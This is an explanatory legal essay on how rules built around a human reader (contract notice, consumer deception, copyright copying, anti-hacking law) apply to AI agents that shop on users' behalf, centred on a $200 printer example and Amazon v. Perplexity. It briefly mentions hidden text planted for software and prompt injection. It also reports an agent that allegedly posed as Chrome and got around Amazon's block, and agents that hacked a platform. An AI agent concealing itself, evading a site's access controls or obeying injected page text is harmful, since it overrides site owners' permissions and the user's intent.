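# Legal rules that assume a human reader, and how they apply to AI agents

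## How legal rules assume a human reader

Many legal rules depend on a person seeing, reading, understanding, enjoying or agreeing to something. A seller's terms bind a buyer who had a fair chance to read them and then agreed. An advertisement breaks the law if it would mislead an ordinary shopper. In the European Union, a website generally needs a visitor's consent before it stores tracking files on the visitor's device. The people who wrote these rules seldom specified a human reader, because they had no other kind in mind. Software now reads, compares and buys on people's behalf, so courts and regulators have to decide what the rules require when no person looked.

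The web was built on the same assumption. In *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) find it in page code that arranges text for the eye, in advertising that sells human attention, and in CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. They want to rebuild the web around software readers. Publishers who block such software plainly disagree with that goal, but the current web still assumes a human reader.

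### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out a task for someone by reading web pages and taking actions such as clicking or paying. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for, and the provider is the company that supplies and runs the agent. Older web crawlers indexed pages to send people to them. Bandara and colleagues point out that an agent can book the flight or finish the order without the user ever opening the page.

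Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, sorts delegation to AI agents into four levels. At the first, the agent fills a cart or drafts a form and a person explicitly approves it. At the second, the agent handles routine, low-stakes tasks, such as renewals, within limits the user has set. At the third, it books, buys or signs under an authority that the merchant can verify. At the fourth, it carries out a whole chain of comparing, booking, paying and forwarding the invoice. Even at the first level, the person's approval may not be fully informed, because they approve the agent's account of an offer, which can omit an arbitration clause or a charge that starts next month.

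### A printer for at most $200

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a printer for at most $200. The agent reads a product review behind a publisher's paywall, passes a sponsored listing, and answers a cookie banner. It accepts the shop's terms, which include an arbitration clause (a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court). Then it buys a $180 printer that comes with an ink plan, which is free for 30 days and costs $12 a month after that. No person looks at any of these pages at the time. The user notices the plan after five charges totaling $60.

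The price is within the limit on the day of purchase. The first monthly charge brings the total to $192, the second to $204, and by the time the user notices, it is $240. The user never said whether "at most $200" meant the checkout price or everything the purchase would cost, so it is unclear whether the agent followed its instruction.

### Three ways of taking in a page

An agent can take in a shop's page in at least three ways, so what it gets often differs from what the page showed.

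An AI agent can work from screenshots. The software captures the page as an image and the model interprets it, which is the closest match to a person looking at a screen. The image preserves layout, colour, type size and text inside photographs. It leaves out text further down the page, the contents of closed menus, and notes that appear only when the pointer rests on a word. Faint or tiny print can blur if the software shrinks the image. A person might scroll down or lean closer, though many people do neither.

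The second route is through the page's code. The agent takes text and structure from the underlying file, or from the simplified outline that browsers build for blind people's screen readers. Code can include things no sighted visitor would notice, such as white text on a white background, collapsed sections, or image descriptions, and some of this text may have been planted for software alone. Visual emphasis mostly disappears. If the shop prints "FREE INK" in huge green letters and "$12 a month after 30 days" in small grey ones, the agent may receive two lines of text with little to show which was more prominent. That could leave it better informed than a hurried human shopper. But the agent misses words that exist only inside an image and anything a script adds after the agent has fetched the code.

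With a data feed, there may be no page at all. The merchant supplies a record with fields for the product's name, price, stock and delivery time. The record is precise and can contain things that shoppers never see, such as internal product codes, but it omits anything the format has no field for. If the printer's record gives a price of 180 and has no place for a subscription, the agent receives nothing about the ink plan. Bandara and colleagues propose that sites publish a human version and an agent version side by side during a transition. Somebody would then have to keep the two consistent, and a disclosure could appear in one and not the other.

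Agents can combine these methods within a single task, so a printout of the shop's page is not enough to establish what the agent was told about the ink plan. A judge needs a record of the version the agent received.

### Three kinds of human-reader rule

Human-reader rules differ in how much they need from the reader, and copyright law supplies an example of each kind.

The U.S. Congress's *An Act To amend and consolidate the Acts respecting copyright* (1909) contains two kinds of rule that assume a human reader. The first is a fair-opportunity rule, which requires only that someone have a reasonable chance to perceive the information. The Act required the owner of the copyright in a book to print a copyright notice on the title page or the page after it. This was enough even if a later infringer had never opened the book. The second is an actual-perception rule, which depends on what a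 particular person knew or believed. If the notice was missing from a copy by accident, the owner could still recover from anyone who began infringing "after actual notice", but could not collect damages from an innocent infringer whom the omission had misled. Rules that require real agreement are also actual-perception rules.

The remaining kind, the imagined-reader rule, needs no real reader. American courts have used an imagined "ordinary observer" to decide whether one work infringes another. Grimmelmann (2015), in *Copyright for Literate Robots*, cites Judge Learned Hand's version, under which the works are too similar if this observer, when not looking for differences, would overlook them and find the same appeal in both. Consumer law similarly uses an imagined ordinary buyer, called the "reasonable consumer" (or "average consumer" in EU law). Courts judge whether a message misleads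 by how this buyer would likely understand it.

Some rules fit more than one category. Notice in contract law covers both people who knew of a term and those who should have known of it. The enjoyment purpose in Japanese copyright law concerns what someone intended a person to experience.

AI agents disrupt actual-perception rules the most, because those rules depend on a person having seen the information. If nobody looked at the printer page, no person knew about the ink plan, however clearly the shop described it. Applied literally, the rule could let users avoid knowledge of anything inconvenient by sending software to read it. A court can avoid that result through attribution, the legal decision that an act done through software counts as the act of a particular person. Rida, writing about European law, takes the orthodox view that the agent has no legal personality and that its click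 binds the user only within the authority the user gave. That approach works reasonably well for acts but is harder to extend to states of mind, because treating the user as having known what was on the page is a bigger step than treating the agent's click as the user's.

Fair-opportunity rules work better for AI agents, since they never required anyone to read. The shop can argue that it met its duty by displaying the $12 charge properly. The dispute is then over whose opportunity counts, and through which channel. A charge that is prominent on the screen may be missing from the feed, and requiring large type doesn't help software that reads code.

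When a rule asks how an imagined reader would understand a message, a court can still apply it to a message read by an agent, but the answer may not match what happened. The green and grey lettering might mislead an ordinary person even though the agent registered both lines correctly. Conversely, the agent might be misled by a false statement in invisible text that no ordinary person would have seen. Rida warns against raising the standard because the consumer has software to help, and against dropping the consumer from the analysis because the software made the choice. Rida would keep the human benchmark and examine the conduct of the businesses that designed the interface and the tool. This protects the assisted buyer from a tougher standard, but a human benchmark gives little help in judging the message itself when only the software was deceived.

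### The piano roll case

An American copyright case filed in 1902 concerned a text that only a machine could read. White-Smith, a Boston music publisher, sued the Apollo Company, which sold player pianos and the perforated paper rolls that worked them. The holes in a moving roll let air into ducts, and the air pressure sounded the notes. Two of the rolls played "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe", songs whose copyrights White-Smith owned. That year, 70,000 to 75,000 such instruments were in use in the United States, and at least a million rolls were made there. Copyright law gave the owner the sole right of "copying" a musical composition, so the courts had to decide whether a roll was a copy.

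White-Smith argued that the law protected a composer's conception however it was expressed, because music is meant for the ear as writing is for the eye. Apollo answered that the law protected only the tangible thing, the printed sheet. Much of the evidence concerned whether a person could read a piano roll. In *Punched Holes*, a history of the case, Paul (2024) describes how Leonard McWhood, a music teacher at Vassar and Columbia, testified for White-Smith that rolls were a form of notation. When Apollo's lawyers asked him to transcribe one, he gave up after 20 minutes, and his transcription was inverted. The director of the company that made the rolls testified that even he could not place a note accurately without a measuring rule.

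The Supreme Court ruled for Apollo in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* on February 24, 1908. Justice William Day (1908) defined a copy of a musical composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation", wording he took from an expert witness. He found support for this definition in parts of the statute that presupposed paper. Owners had to deposit copies with the Librarian of Congress and put a notice on some visible portion of the work, and infringers forfeited "every sheet". Earlier American and English decisions had reached the same result, and Day thought Congress might well have acquiesced in them, since it had later amended the law without overriding them. He also doubted that Congress had ever meant to let courts ban music boxes, which the publisher's theory would seem to cover.

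Some testimony suggested that a person with great skill and patience might be able to read a roll, but the Court found that the weight of the evidence was against this. The test was odd because it made a roll's legal status depend on how well people could read it, so enough practice by enough musicians could in principle have changed that status.

Day accepted that the makers might be using music without paying for it, but said this was a matter for the legislature. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes concurred because of the precedents, but argued in a separate opinion from the purpose of the right. He reasoned that a composer invents an arrangement of sounds, so protection ought to reach anything that mechanically reproduces it. If the statute was too narrow for that, he thought Congress should widen it unless some other policy stood in the way.

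### What Congress did about it

Another policy concern stood in the way of extending copyright to music rolls, because a win for White-Smith could have handed much of the industry to one firm. The Aeolian Company, the largest American maker of mechanical instruments, had encouraged and financed White-Smith's suit. According to Paul, Aeolian had secretly signed contracts that gave it the exclusive right to make rolls from several publishers' catalogues for 35 years, in return for a 10 percent royalty. That right would exist only if a court or Congress extended copyright to rolls.

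Congress was considering whether copyright should cover mechanical reproduction before the Supreme Court ruled on the question. A 1956 study by Cornell law professor Harry Henn, which appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960), traces a series of bills from 1906 onwards that would have covered it. The committees postponed the bills until the Court had ruled, then resumed hearings a month after the decision. By then few people opposed creating such a right, and the dispute was over whether it should be absolute.

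Congress responded on March 4, 1909, by giving composers control over any form of record from which their music "may be read or reproduced". Once an owner had used the music on a roll or disc, or allowed someone else to, any other manufacturer could do the same for two cents a copy. Henn attributes this compulsory licence to the fear of an Aeolian monopoly. White-Smith's treasurer called the danger greatly exaggerated, and Henn leaves the question open.

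The episode gives some support to judges who leave such problems to the legislature. A court could have ruled that a roll was a copy, but it could hardly have set a price of two cents and opened the market to Aeolian's rivals. Waiting also had a drawback, because the new right covered only music published and copyrighted after the Act took effect, so "Kentucky Babe", copyrighted in the 1890s, never gained it. And Congress acted within about a year largely because it had been drafting bills since 1906. Where no bill is pending, a judge's deference may settle the matter for much longer.

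Day's argument from legislative silence also does not apply well to AI agents. Congress had amended copyright law after courts ruled on perforated rolls, so Day could read its silence as approval. Silence about agents mostly means that the legislature had not thought about them when it wrote the rule.

In Henn's words, the 1909 Act changed the result of White-Smith "but not the underlying rationale", and the idea that a copy must be legible to the eye lingered until Congress rewrote the whole statute in 1976, 68 years after the decision. The definition of "copies" in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) covers objects from which a work can be perceived, reproduced or otherwise communicated, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". In its notes to the U.S. Code's *Copyrights*, the House committee explains that the matching language on which works copyright protects was meant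 to avoid the "artificial and largely unjustifiable distinctions" that came from White-Smith. Even after the 1976 rewrite, courts still judged infringement by what an ordinary observer would notice.

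## Who visits a website when an agent does the browsing

The printer agent starts by opening a web page, and a court may need to decide who visited it. The user asked for a printer but may have been asleep at the time. The provider's software chose the page and every click on it. The court could treat the user, the provider, or both as the visitor.

Who counts as the visitor determines who needs the shop's permission. If it is the user, the shop has let in a customer who is using software. If it is the provider, the provider needs its own permission, which the shop can refuse even if the customer wants to use the agent there. Whether the user has to pay for the printer is a separate question of attribution.

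American courts have faced this problem mainly in cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking statute that allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. It applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. In August 2026, in Amazon v. Perplexity, a federal appeals court decided for the first time how that wording applies to an AI agent.

### How Comet shopped on Amazon

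Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The law firm WSGR summarises how the Assistant works, as the appeals court described it. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.com, the browser fetches the page. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which analyse them and send back instructions for the Assistant to carry out in the browser. Amazon's servers therefore deal only with the user's computer, even though the instructions come from Perplexity's servers.

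Amazon (2025) told Perplexity in a letter of October 31 that it had noticed the Assistant in its store in early August, even though Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon had then asked Perplexity's chief business officer to have the agent operate openly, and by Amazon's account he refused. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around it within 24 hours. Amazon protested to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on November 4.

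In its complaint, Amazon called Perplexity an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Perplexity publicly accused Amazon of "litigious bullying" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025) and attributed the lawsuit to lost advertising, which Amazon denies.

### The injunction

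To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also sued under California's equivalent, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

Amazon had a helpful precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures let people manage several social networks from one site, and Facebook's users willingly gave it their passwords. It continued after Facebook told it to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the decision as holding that a platform can revoke a third party's access even when users have consented, and that access after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized. Amazon's situation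 was very similar, since its customers were willing, it had refused in writing, and Perplexity had continued.

Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco thought the question close but sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026. She reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's (Yona, 2026, *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*). Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while the case proceeds, barred Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of Amazon's site. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it could take effect on March 17.

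Two coalitions then filed briefs supporting Perplexity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed with several others, including Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. EFF argued that the CFAA requires "access" and that Perplexity itself does not access Amazon. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University were more worried about who else a ruling for Amazon would affect. Journalists and researchers study online platforms with browser extensions and similar tools, often with help from volunteers who let the tools into their accounts, and the Knight Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the CFAA would endanger this work. The worry is reasonable because a letter was enough to revoke access in Power Ventures, and a platform could send a similar letter to people investigating it.

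### Why the appeals court chose the user

At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested an analogy that favoured Amazon, saying that perhaps the user hands Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung said, according to a news report on Stockopedia.

On August 4, 2026, Tung's court adopted a different analogy when a three-judge panel threw out the injunction in an opinion by Judge Milan Smith. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the panel read "access" to mean entering a computer system. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, so Perplexity had not entered directly. The panel decided that Perplexity had not entered through the Assistant either. The user had entered, with the Assistant's help, and receiving screenshots and sending back instructions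 did not count as entering.

The Assistant could not be the one that entered either, because the panel read "whoever" to mean a person and considered the Assistant, however advanced, "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the passage and welcomes the result.

That conclusion rules out the Assistant as the visitor, but it doesn't settle whether the visitor is the user or Perplexity, because both can use tools. The definition of "whoever" that the panel quoted expressly includes companies. A company that uses a script as a tool to break into a server is still the intruder. The important finding was therefore whose computer contacted Amazon's, which Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) also treats as decisive.

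Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they sent the Assistant instructions on what to do inside the protected parts of the site. This argument has some force. Someone who tells a friend over the phone which shelf to look at in a shop hasn't entered the shop. But the comparison gets weaker as the friend decides less, and a Comet user might decide nothing between asking for a printer and getting one.

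The panel supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes narrowly. The CFAA uses the same words for crimes and for private lawsuits, so a broad reading in Amazon's favour would also have made more conduct criminal. If Perplexity's access was illegal, the customers who allowed it might be criminals too, and the panel was unwilling to risk that under a law meant to stop hacking.

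The panel also had to deal with Power Ventures. Cooley explains that the case differed because the company's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. Ropes & Gray adds that the 2016 court focused on authorization and assumed, with little analysis, that access had occurred. The panel found a closer match in Meta v. BrandTotal, a 2022 trial-court ruling about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does much more than that extension did, since it clicks and buys, but with both products the company's servers did not contact the platform's.

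Because the claim failed on access, the panel did not need to decide whether Perplexity had permission. Amazon's warnings, the Chrome label and the evaded barrier were mostly evidence about permission, so they did little to help Amazon's case.

The panel's ruling on the California statute seems less secure. That law defines access more broadly and, as the panel acknowledged, covers a person "accessing or causing the access". Sending the instruction that produces a click looks a lot like causing access. The panel nevertheless held that the user was the relevant person and that the two claims must succeed or fail together.

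Amazon also lost on the other requirements for an injunction. It had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the panel found this weak and abstract as evidence of harm. Its security argument was stronger in principle. Educated Guesswork describes the main danger as prompt injection, where text on a page takes control of the agent reading it. But Amazon had produced little evidence that the Assistant created such risks. After the hearing, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the law firm Bristows wonders whether the panel would have been more receptive had the hack come earlier. Better evidence of danger might support an injunction on some other claim, but it would not change who accessed Amazon.

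The panel ruled narrowly. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," Smith wrote. The ruling covers only "access" by this Assistant under these two statutes, on the evidence so far, and leaves other claims open. Because the case had not reached trial, the ruling is also a prediction about who would probably win. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on August 18. Its petition, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026), argued that the decision had "degraded website owners' ability to set the terms" for AI agents. The court refused on September 10.

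### Recorded television and concert tickets

Courts have long argued about who acts when a company's machine carries out a customer's order. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's article, compares the Amazon ruling with two of these disputes.

The Cablevision case of 2008 concerned a cable company that let customers record television programmes on equipment at the company's premises. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement, and an appeals court in New York held that the customers, not the company, had made the copies, because they pressed the button to record.

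This is the same result as in Amazon v. Perplexity, but for a different reason. Cablevision owned the recorders and the storage, so it would have lost if the outcome had depended on where the machines were. The case supports a wider rule that whoever gives the order performs the act, wherever the equipment is. That rule could protect a provider that runs its agent entirely in its own data centre, which the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may not.

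I don't think the button can carry that much weight for AI agents, however.

The more choices the software makes, the less a user's request resembles pressing "record" on a machine. A viewer who presses "record" has already picked the programme, whereas a user who asks for a printer for at most $200 leaves the software to pick the shop, the model and the ink plan.

Ticketmaster v. RMG, from 2007, points the other way. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to quickly buy up seats for events such as the Hannah Montana tour, and Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman calls the facts murky but understands that the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG helped, for instance by relaying their requests through internet addresses associated with RMG so that Ticketmaster would block fewer requests. If the user of a tool is always the visitor, Ticketmaster should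 arguably have pursued only the brokers.

The relaying offers one way to reconcile the cases, because it put RMG's systems between the brokers and Ticketmaster, whereas Perplexity's servers did not sit between its users and Amazon. Goldman offers another way, suggesting that Amazon might also deserve to win, but on different legal theories. He expects courts to look harder at what providers do to help their users, and to treat a provider as the actor once its help passes a threshold that is still unclear. He thinks this would make outcomes inconsistent and lawsuits expensive to defend.

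### What could make the provider the visitor

A provider takes the clearest risk when its own servers contact the site. Suppose the printer agent runs in a browser in the provider's data centre and logs in with the user's stored password. If the shop has told the provider to stay out, the facts closely resemble those in Power Ventures. Ordering through the provider's own accounts would be riskier still. Amazon alleges that Perplexity did this in 2024 with an earlier tool, "Buy with Pro", which, according to Retail Insight Network, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. It is hard to see how the customer could be the only visitor in that arrangement.

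Control and autonomy also matter, though no one knows how much. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving room for liability where a company has more control over its agent. An agent that buys a printer when the user asks for one is close to Comet. If an agent notices the old printer failing, picks a shop and orders a replacement without being asked, a court has much less user direction to rely on.

The test's weakness is that two agents could buy the same printer from the same shop with the same clicks, yet only the provider that ran its browser remotely would risk liability under the CFAA, an anti-hacking law. Providers could avoid that risk by running the browser on the user's computer. Still, the CFAA is about entering computers, so the route of entry is at least relevant, and network records can usually show that route. A judge would want to know which computer sent the requests, whose account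 they used, and who or what chose each step.

The word "whoever" does not limit a visit to one person. When an agent runs remotely, a court could find that the user and the provider both accessed the site, and then ask separately whether each had permission. That seems to fit shared control better than choosing only one of them as the visitor.

### What the site's terms can still do

In a footnote, the panel said that its ruling leaves Amazon free to regulate its users' access through its terms of service. If the user is the visitor, it is the user who breaks those terms by sending a forbidden agent. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's rules on agents are addressed to users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", not to companies like Perplexity.

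An ordinary customer seems unlikely to face criminal liability. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from off-limits parts of a computer, not by using permitted parts for an improper purpose. Customers are allowed into their own accounts. But the appeals court's answer protects them only because the site lets them in, so a customer whose account Amazon had closed would have a weaker defence. For most users, the realistic risk is probably losing the account.

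Companies can also face serious contract claims. The data firm hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn after collecting information from public profiles. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction. A similar claim against a provider requires proof that the provider itself agreed to the terms. Amazon could try to prove this with the "Buy with Pro" accounts, if Perplexity accepted the terms when it opened them. Otherwise, Amazon could bring claims that don't require a contract with Perplexity, such as interference with Amazon's customer contracts or trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's property, including servers.

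On September 20, 2026, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that its access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which need the cooperation of the restaurants they take orders for. This comparison assumes that the agent is a separate business dealing with the shop, whereas Perplexity argues that the agent is part of the customer's browser.

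On September 21, back in the trial court, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, alleging that server evidence contradicts what Perplexity told the judges. The ruling depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so if Amazon can disprove that, the question of who visited its store would be open again.

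## Whether copyright treats machine reading like human reading

Whoever counts as the visitor, the agent has to copy the printer review to read it, and copyright law regulates copying. The agent therefore needs either permission or an exception, while a person reading the same review in a magazine needs neither because they copy nothing.

### The freedom to read

Copyright gives authors only certain exclusive rights over their work. In the United States, these cover copying a work, adapting it, distributing copies to the public, and performing or displaying it publicly. Grimmelmann points out that reading isn't among them. Someone who reads a whole magazine at a newsstand doesn't infringe copyright, and neither does a shopper who memorises a review and acts on its advice.

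Applying copyright to reading was simple in print, because reading made no copy. A computer copies a page into memory and often saves it to disk so that it loads faster next time. An AI agent makes further copies. It may take a screenshot, send it to the provider's servers, feed the text into the model and keep a log of the task.

Some of these copies may be too brief to count. American law requires a copy to last for more than a "transitory duration", and in the Cablevision case the court held that a buffer storing each fragment of a programme for at most 1.2 seconds did not meet that requirement. A screenshot kept on a server while the model selects its next click may well last long enough, and a log certainly does.

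For the copies that do count, American courts can apply fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. According to Grimmelmann, fair use keeps ordinary reading lawful now that reading involves copying. A publisher that puts a page on the open web also presumably accepts the copies that a browser needs. It is harder to presume that a publisher accepts an agent's copies if it has put up a paywall or banned agents.

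### Temporary copies in the European Union

Article 5(1) of the EU's 2001 copyright directive exempts some temporary copies from the reproduction right. The copy must be transient or incidental, and an essential part of a technical process. Its only purpose must be to let an intermediary transmit the work over a network or to enable a lawful use. It must also have no economic significance of its own.

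In the 2014 Meltwater case, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who read a website don't need permission for the copies on their screens or in their browser's cache.

The Infopaq litigation concerned a process closer to what an agent does. Infopaq, a Danish company, scanned newspapers, turned the images into text and used software to search the text for its customers' keywords. For each hit, it printed the keyword with the five words on either side. In 2009 the Court held that even an 11-word extract could infringe if the words expressed the author's own intellectual creation, and that the paper printout was not a transient copy. In 2012 it accepted that temporary copies made to help people write summaries served a lawful use, because the law did not restrict writing summaries. The copies still could not generate profit beyond that from the lawful use.

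An agent that reads the printer review, picks a printer and deletes the text has a decent claim to this exception, because copyright law doesn't restrict choosing a printer. A provider that stores the review for weeks, or keeps it to train a later model, probably can't rely on the exception for those copies. In 2017 the Court refused to apply the exception to people streaming pirated films because that use wasn't lawful, and a publisher could argue the same about an agent that bypassed a paywall. The cases differ because the publisher itself put the review online, though only for subscribers.

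The directive's conditions concern the copy and its purpose, so the exception doesn't depend on whether a person ever sees the text. EU law has a separate exception for data mining. According to *Metaphors we judge (AI) by* (Smit, 2026), commercial users can rely on it only if they have lawful access and respect owners' opt-outs.

### Japan's Article 30-4

Japanese law comes closest to an explicit test of whether anyone reads a work in the human sense. Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. The article grew out of a 2009 exception for data analysis, which Parliament broadened in 2018. According to Ueno's *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan*, the 2009 exception made Japan the first country to have one for data analysis.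 Companies as well as researchers can rely on Article 30-4, copyright owners cannot opt out, and it does not require lawful access to the work.

The Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright, explained in 2019 that enjoyment covers satisfying a person's intellectual or emotional needs by taking in the work, so it includes more than pleasure. Reading a dry review to learn about paper jams counts as enjoyment, while taking a computer program apart to see how it works does not. The statute's own examples of non-enjoyment include analysing large quantities of data and computer processing in which no person perceives what the work expresses.

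A person can copy a work for both enjoyment and non-enjoyment purposes at once. In March 2024 a government subcommittee that included Ueno published its "General Understanding on AI and Copyright", which took the view that Article 30-4 does not apply at all in such cases. Its example was a developer who gives an existing model extra training on certain works so that the model will output some of their original expression. The document is guidance, so a court could depart from it.

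Some Japanese lawyers disagree, arguing that data analysis should always qualify because the statute lists it as an example of non-enjoyment. Ueno finds the subcommittee's reading understandable because Article 47-5 of the same Act separately permits small outputs from analysed works, under its own conditions. Those conditions would mean little if Article 30-4 already covered analysis aimed at producing such outputs.

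Purpose is hard to prove, and the subcommittee was cautious about inferring it from results. It wrote that overlap between a model's outputs and its training material does not necessarily show that the developer wanted it, but that overlap may count as evidence if it happens "remarkably frequently". An earlier draft lacked the word "remarkably", and Ueno objected that businesses wanting to rely on the exception might feel obliged to prevent any frequent overlap.

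Even when the purpose qualifies, the exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests, considering the nature of the work and the circumstances. This limit is known as the proviso. The members all accepted one example, copying a database that is organised for data analysis and offered for sale. The proviso may apply if a news site sells such a database and a company assembles the same one for free by copying articles from the site's public pages. Ueno stresses that this would protect the database, not the individual articles in it.

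The subcommittee's members disagreed about an AI system that trains only on one creator's work, such as the films of Studio Ghibli, and then floods the market with pictures in the same style. The prevailing view was that the proviso doesn't cover this harm as long as the pictures don't reproduce original expression, because copyright doesn't protect style. Several members thought lost demand could count as such harm, and the subcommittee recorded their opinion in the main text.

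### The printer review under Japanese law

Suppose the agent reads the review only to choose a printer. It copies the text, finds that the $180 printer jams less often than its rivals, and buys it. The user sees only a receipt. Article 30-4's example of analysing large quantities of data fits badly, since this is a single review, but its example of processing without human perception fits well. The article also covers any other case where the purpose is not to enjoy the work. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies the same purpose test to retrieval, but reports that no Japanese case law specifically addresses AI agents.

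A publisher could object that the agent gave the user the advice the review was written to provide. A person who read the review for that advice would have enjoyed it in the legal sense, and might have paid to read it. The usual answer is that copyright protects the reviewer's wording, and a finding about paper jams is a fact that anyone may use.

The publisher's better argument rests on the proviso. If most buyers send agents, reviews could lose most of their paying readers. Ueno reads the proviso narrowly and would mostly confine it to databases made for analysis, at least for uses that were already lawful before 2018. Others think it reaches further, and the subcommittee took no position. Pending Japanese lawsuits over fetched news articles may help settle the proviso's scope. Until they do, a judge would want evidence of lost subscriptions and would still have to decide whether copyright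 is meant to prevent the loss of readers to an agent that repeats none of the text.

If the agent instead reports back, "I chose this one because the reviewer had fewer paper jams", it has passed on a fact. But if it retells the review at length and keeps the reviewer's jokes, the user is taking in the reviewer's expression. Anyone who set the agent to do that had an enjoyment purpose when the agent made the copy, so in the subcommittee's view Article 30-4 doesn't cover the copy at all.

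Article 47-5 may still help, because it allows minor use of a published work incidental to searching for information or analysing data. Ueno gives the example of a plagiarism checker that displays the matching passages. The subcommittee thought retrieval-based answers could qualify too. A short quotation supporting the choice of printer has a good chance of qualifying, but a retelling that saves the user from opening the review would be hard to call minor.

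The user might also wait until after the purchase to ask what the review said. The agent would then have copied the review for one purpose and used it for another. Article 49 treats a person who later uses such a copy for enjoyment as having reproduced the work. The order of events therefore matters, and a court would need timestamped records of the user's instructions, the text the agent stored and the text it showed.

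It also has to decide whose purpose counts. Chambers explains that when AI output infringes, the infringer is normally the user, who physically carries out the act, but that courts can hold the business behind the service responsible instead. A provider whose agent attaches a full retelling to every recommendation would struggle to argue that the retelling was its users' purpose. A user whose own computer makes the copies might not need Article 30-4, since Japanese law separately allows some copying for private use.

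### Non-expressive use

American law has no equivalent of Article 30-4, but scholars have drawn a similar principle from its fair-use cases. The law professor Matthew Sag argued in 2009 that copying should not infringe if it does "not communicate the author's original expression to the public", which he called non-expressive use.

Grimmelmann traces the idea to Sega v. Accolade, a 1992 case about video games. Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's console without paying for a licence, so it copied three of Sega's games and studied the code to learn how a game communicated with the console. Accolade's own games contained only trivially small pieces of Sega's code. The court held that copying Sega's games was fair use because it was the only way to reach their ideas and functional parts, which copyright doesn't protect. Accolade's employees studied the games closely but never played them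 as customers would, and Accolade's customers never received Sega's expression.

Courts had also accepted some exact copies as fair use when the copier had a different purpose, as when a newspaper reprinted photographs that were themselves the subject of a scandal. Grimmelmann argues that these cases, together with Sega, allow a company to copy whole works if the copies serve only as input to a process that doesn't use them expressively. In 2015, for example, an appeals court held that Google's scanning of more than 20 million books for its search index was fair use.

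Whether a person views a copy can affect whether making it is fair use. Dish, a satellite television company, copied programmes to test its device for skipping commercials. A trial court held that these copies were not fair use because they were commercial and threatened the market for the programmes. Grimmelmann thinks the result is easier to justify by distinguishing expressive from non-expressive use, because Dish's employees watched the copies.

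The agent that reads a review only to choose a printer is an easy case for the theory, because none of the reviewer's wording reaches anyone. Retelling the review is a harder case. Sag's phrase "to the public" might not fit an agent that reports privately to one user, but it fits much better when a service retells the same review to thousands.

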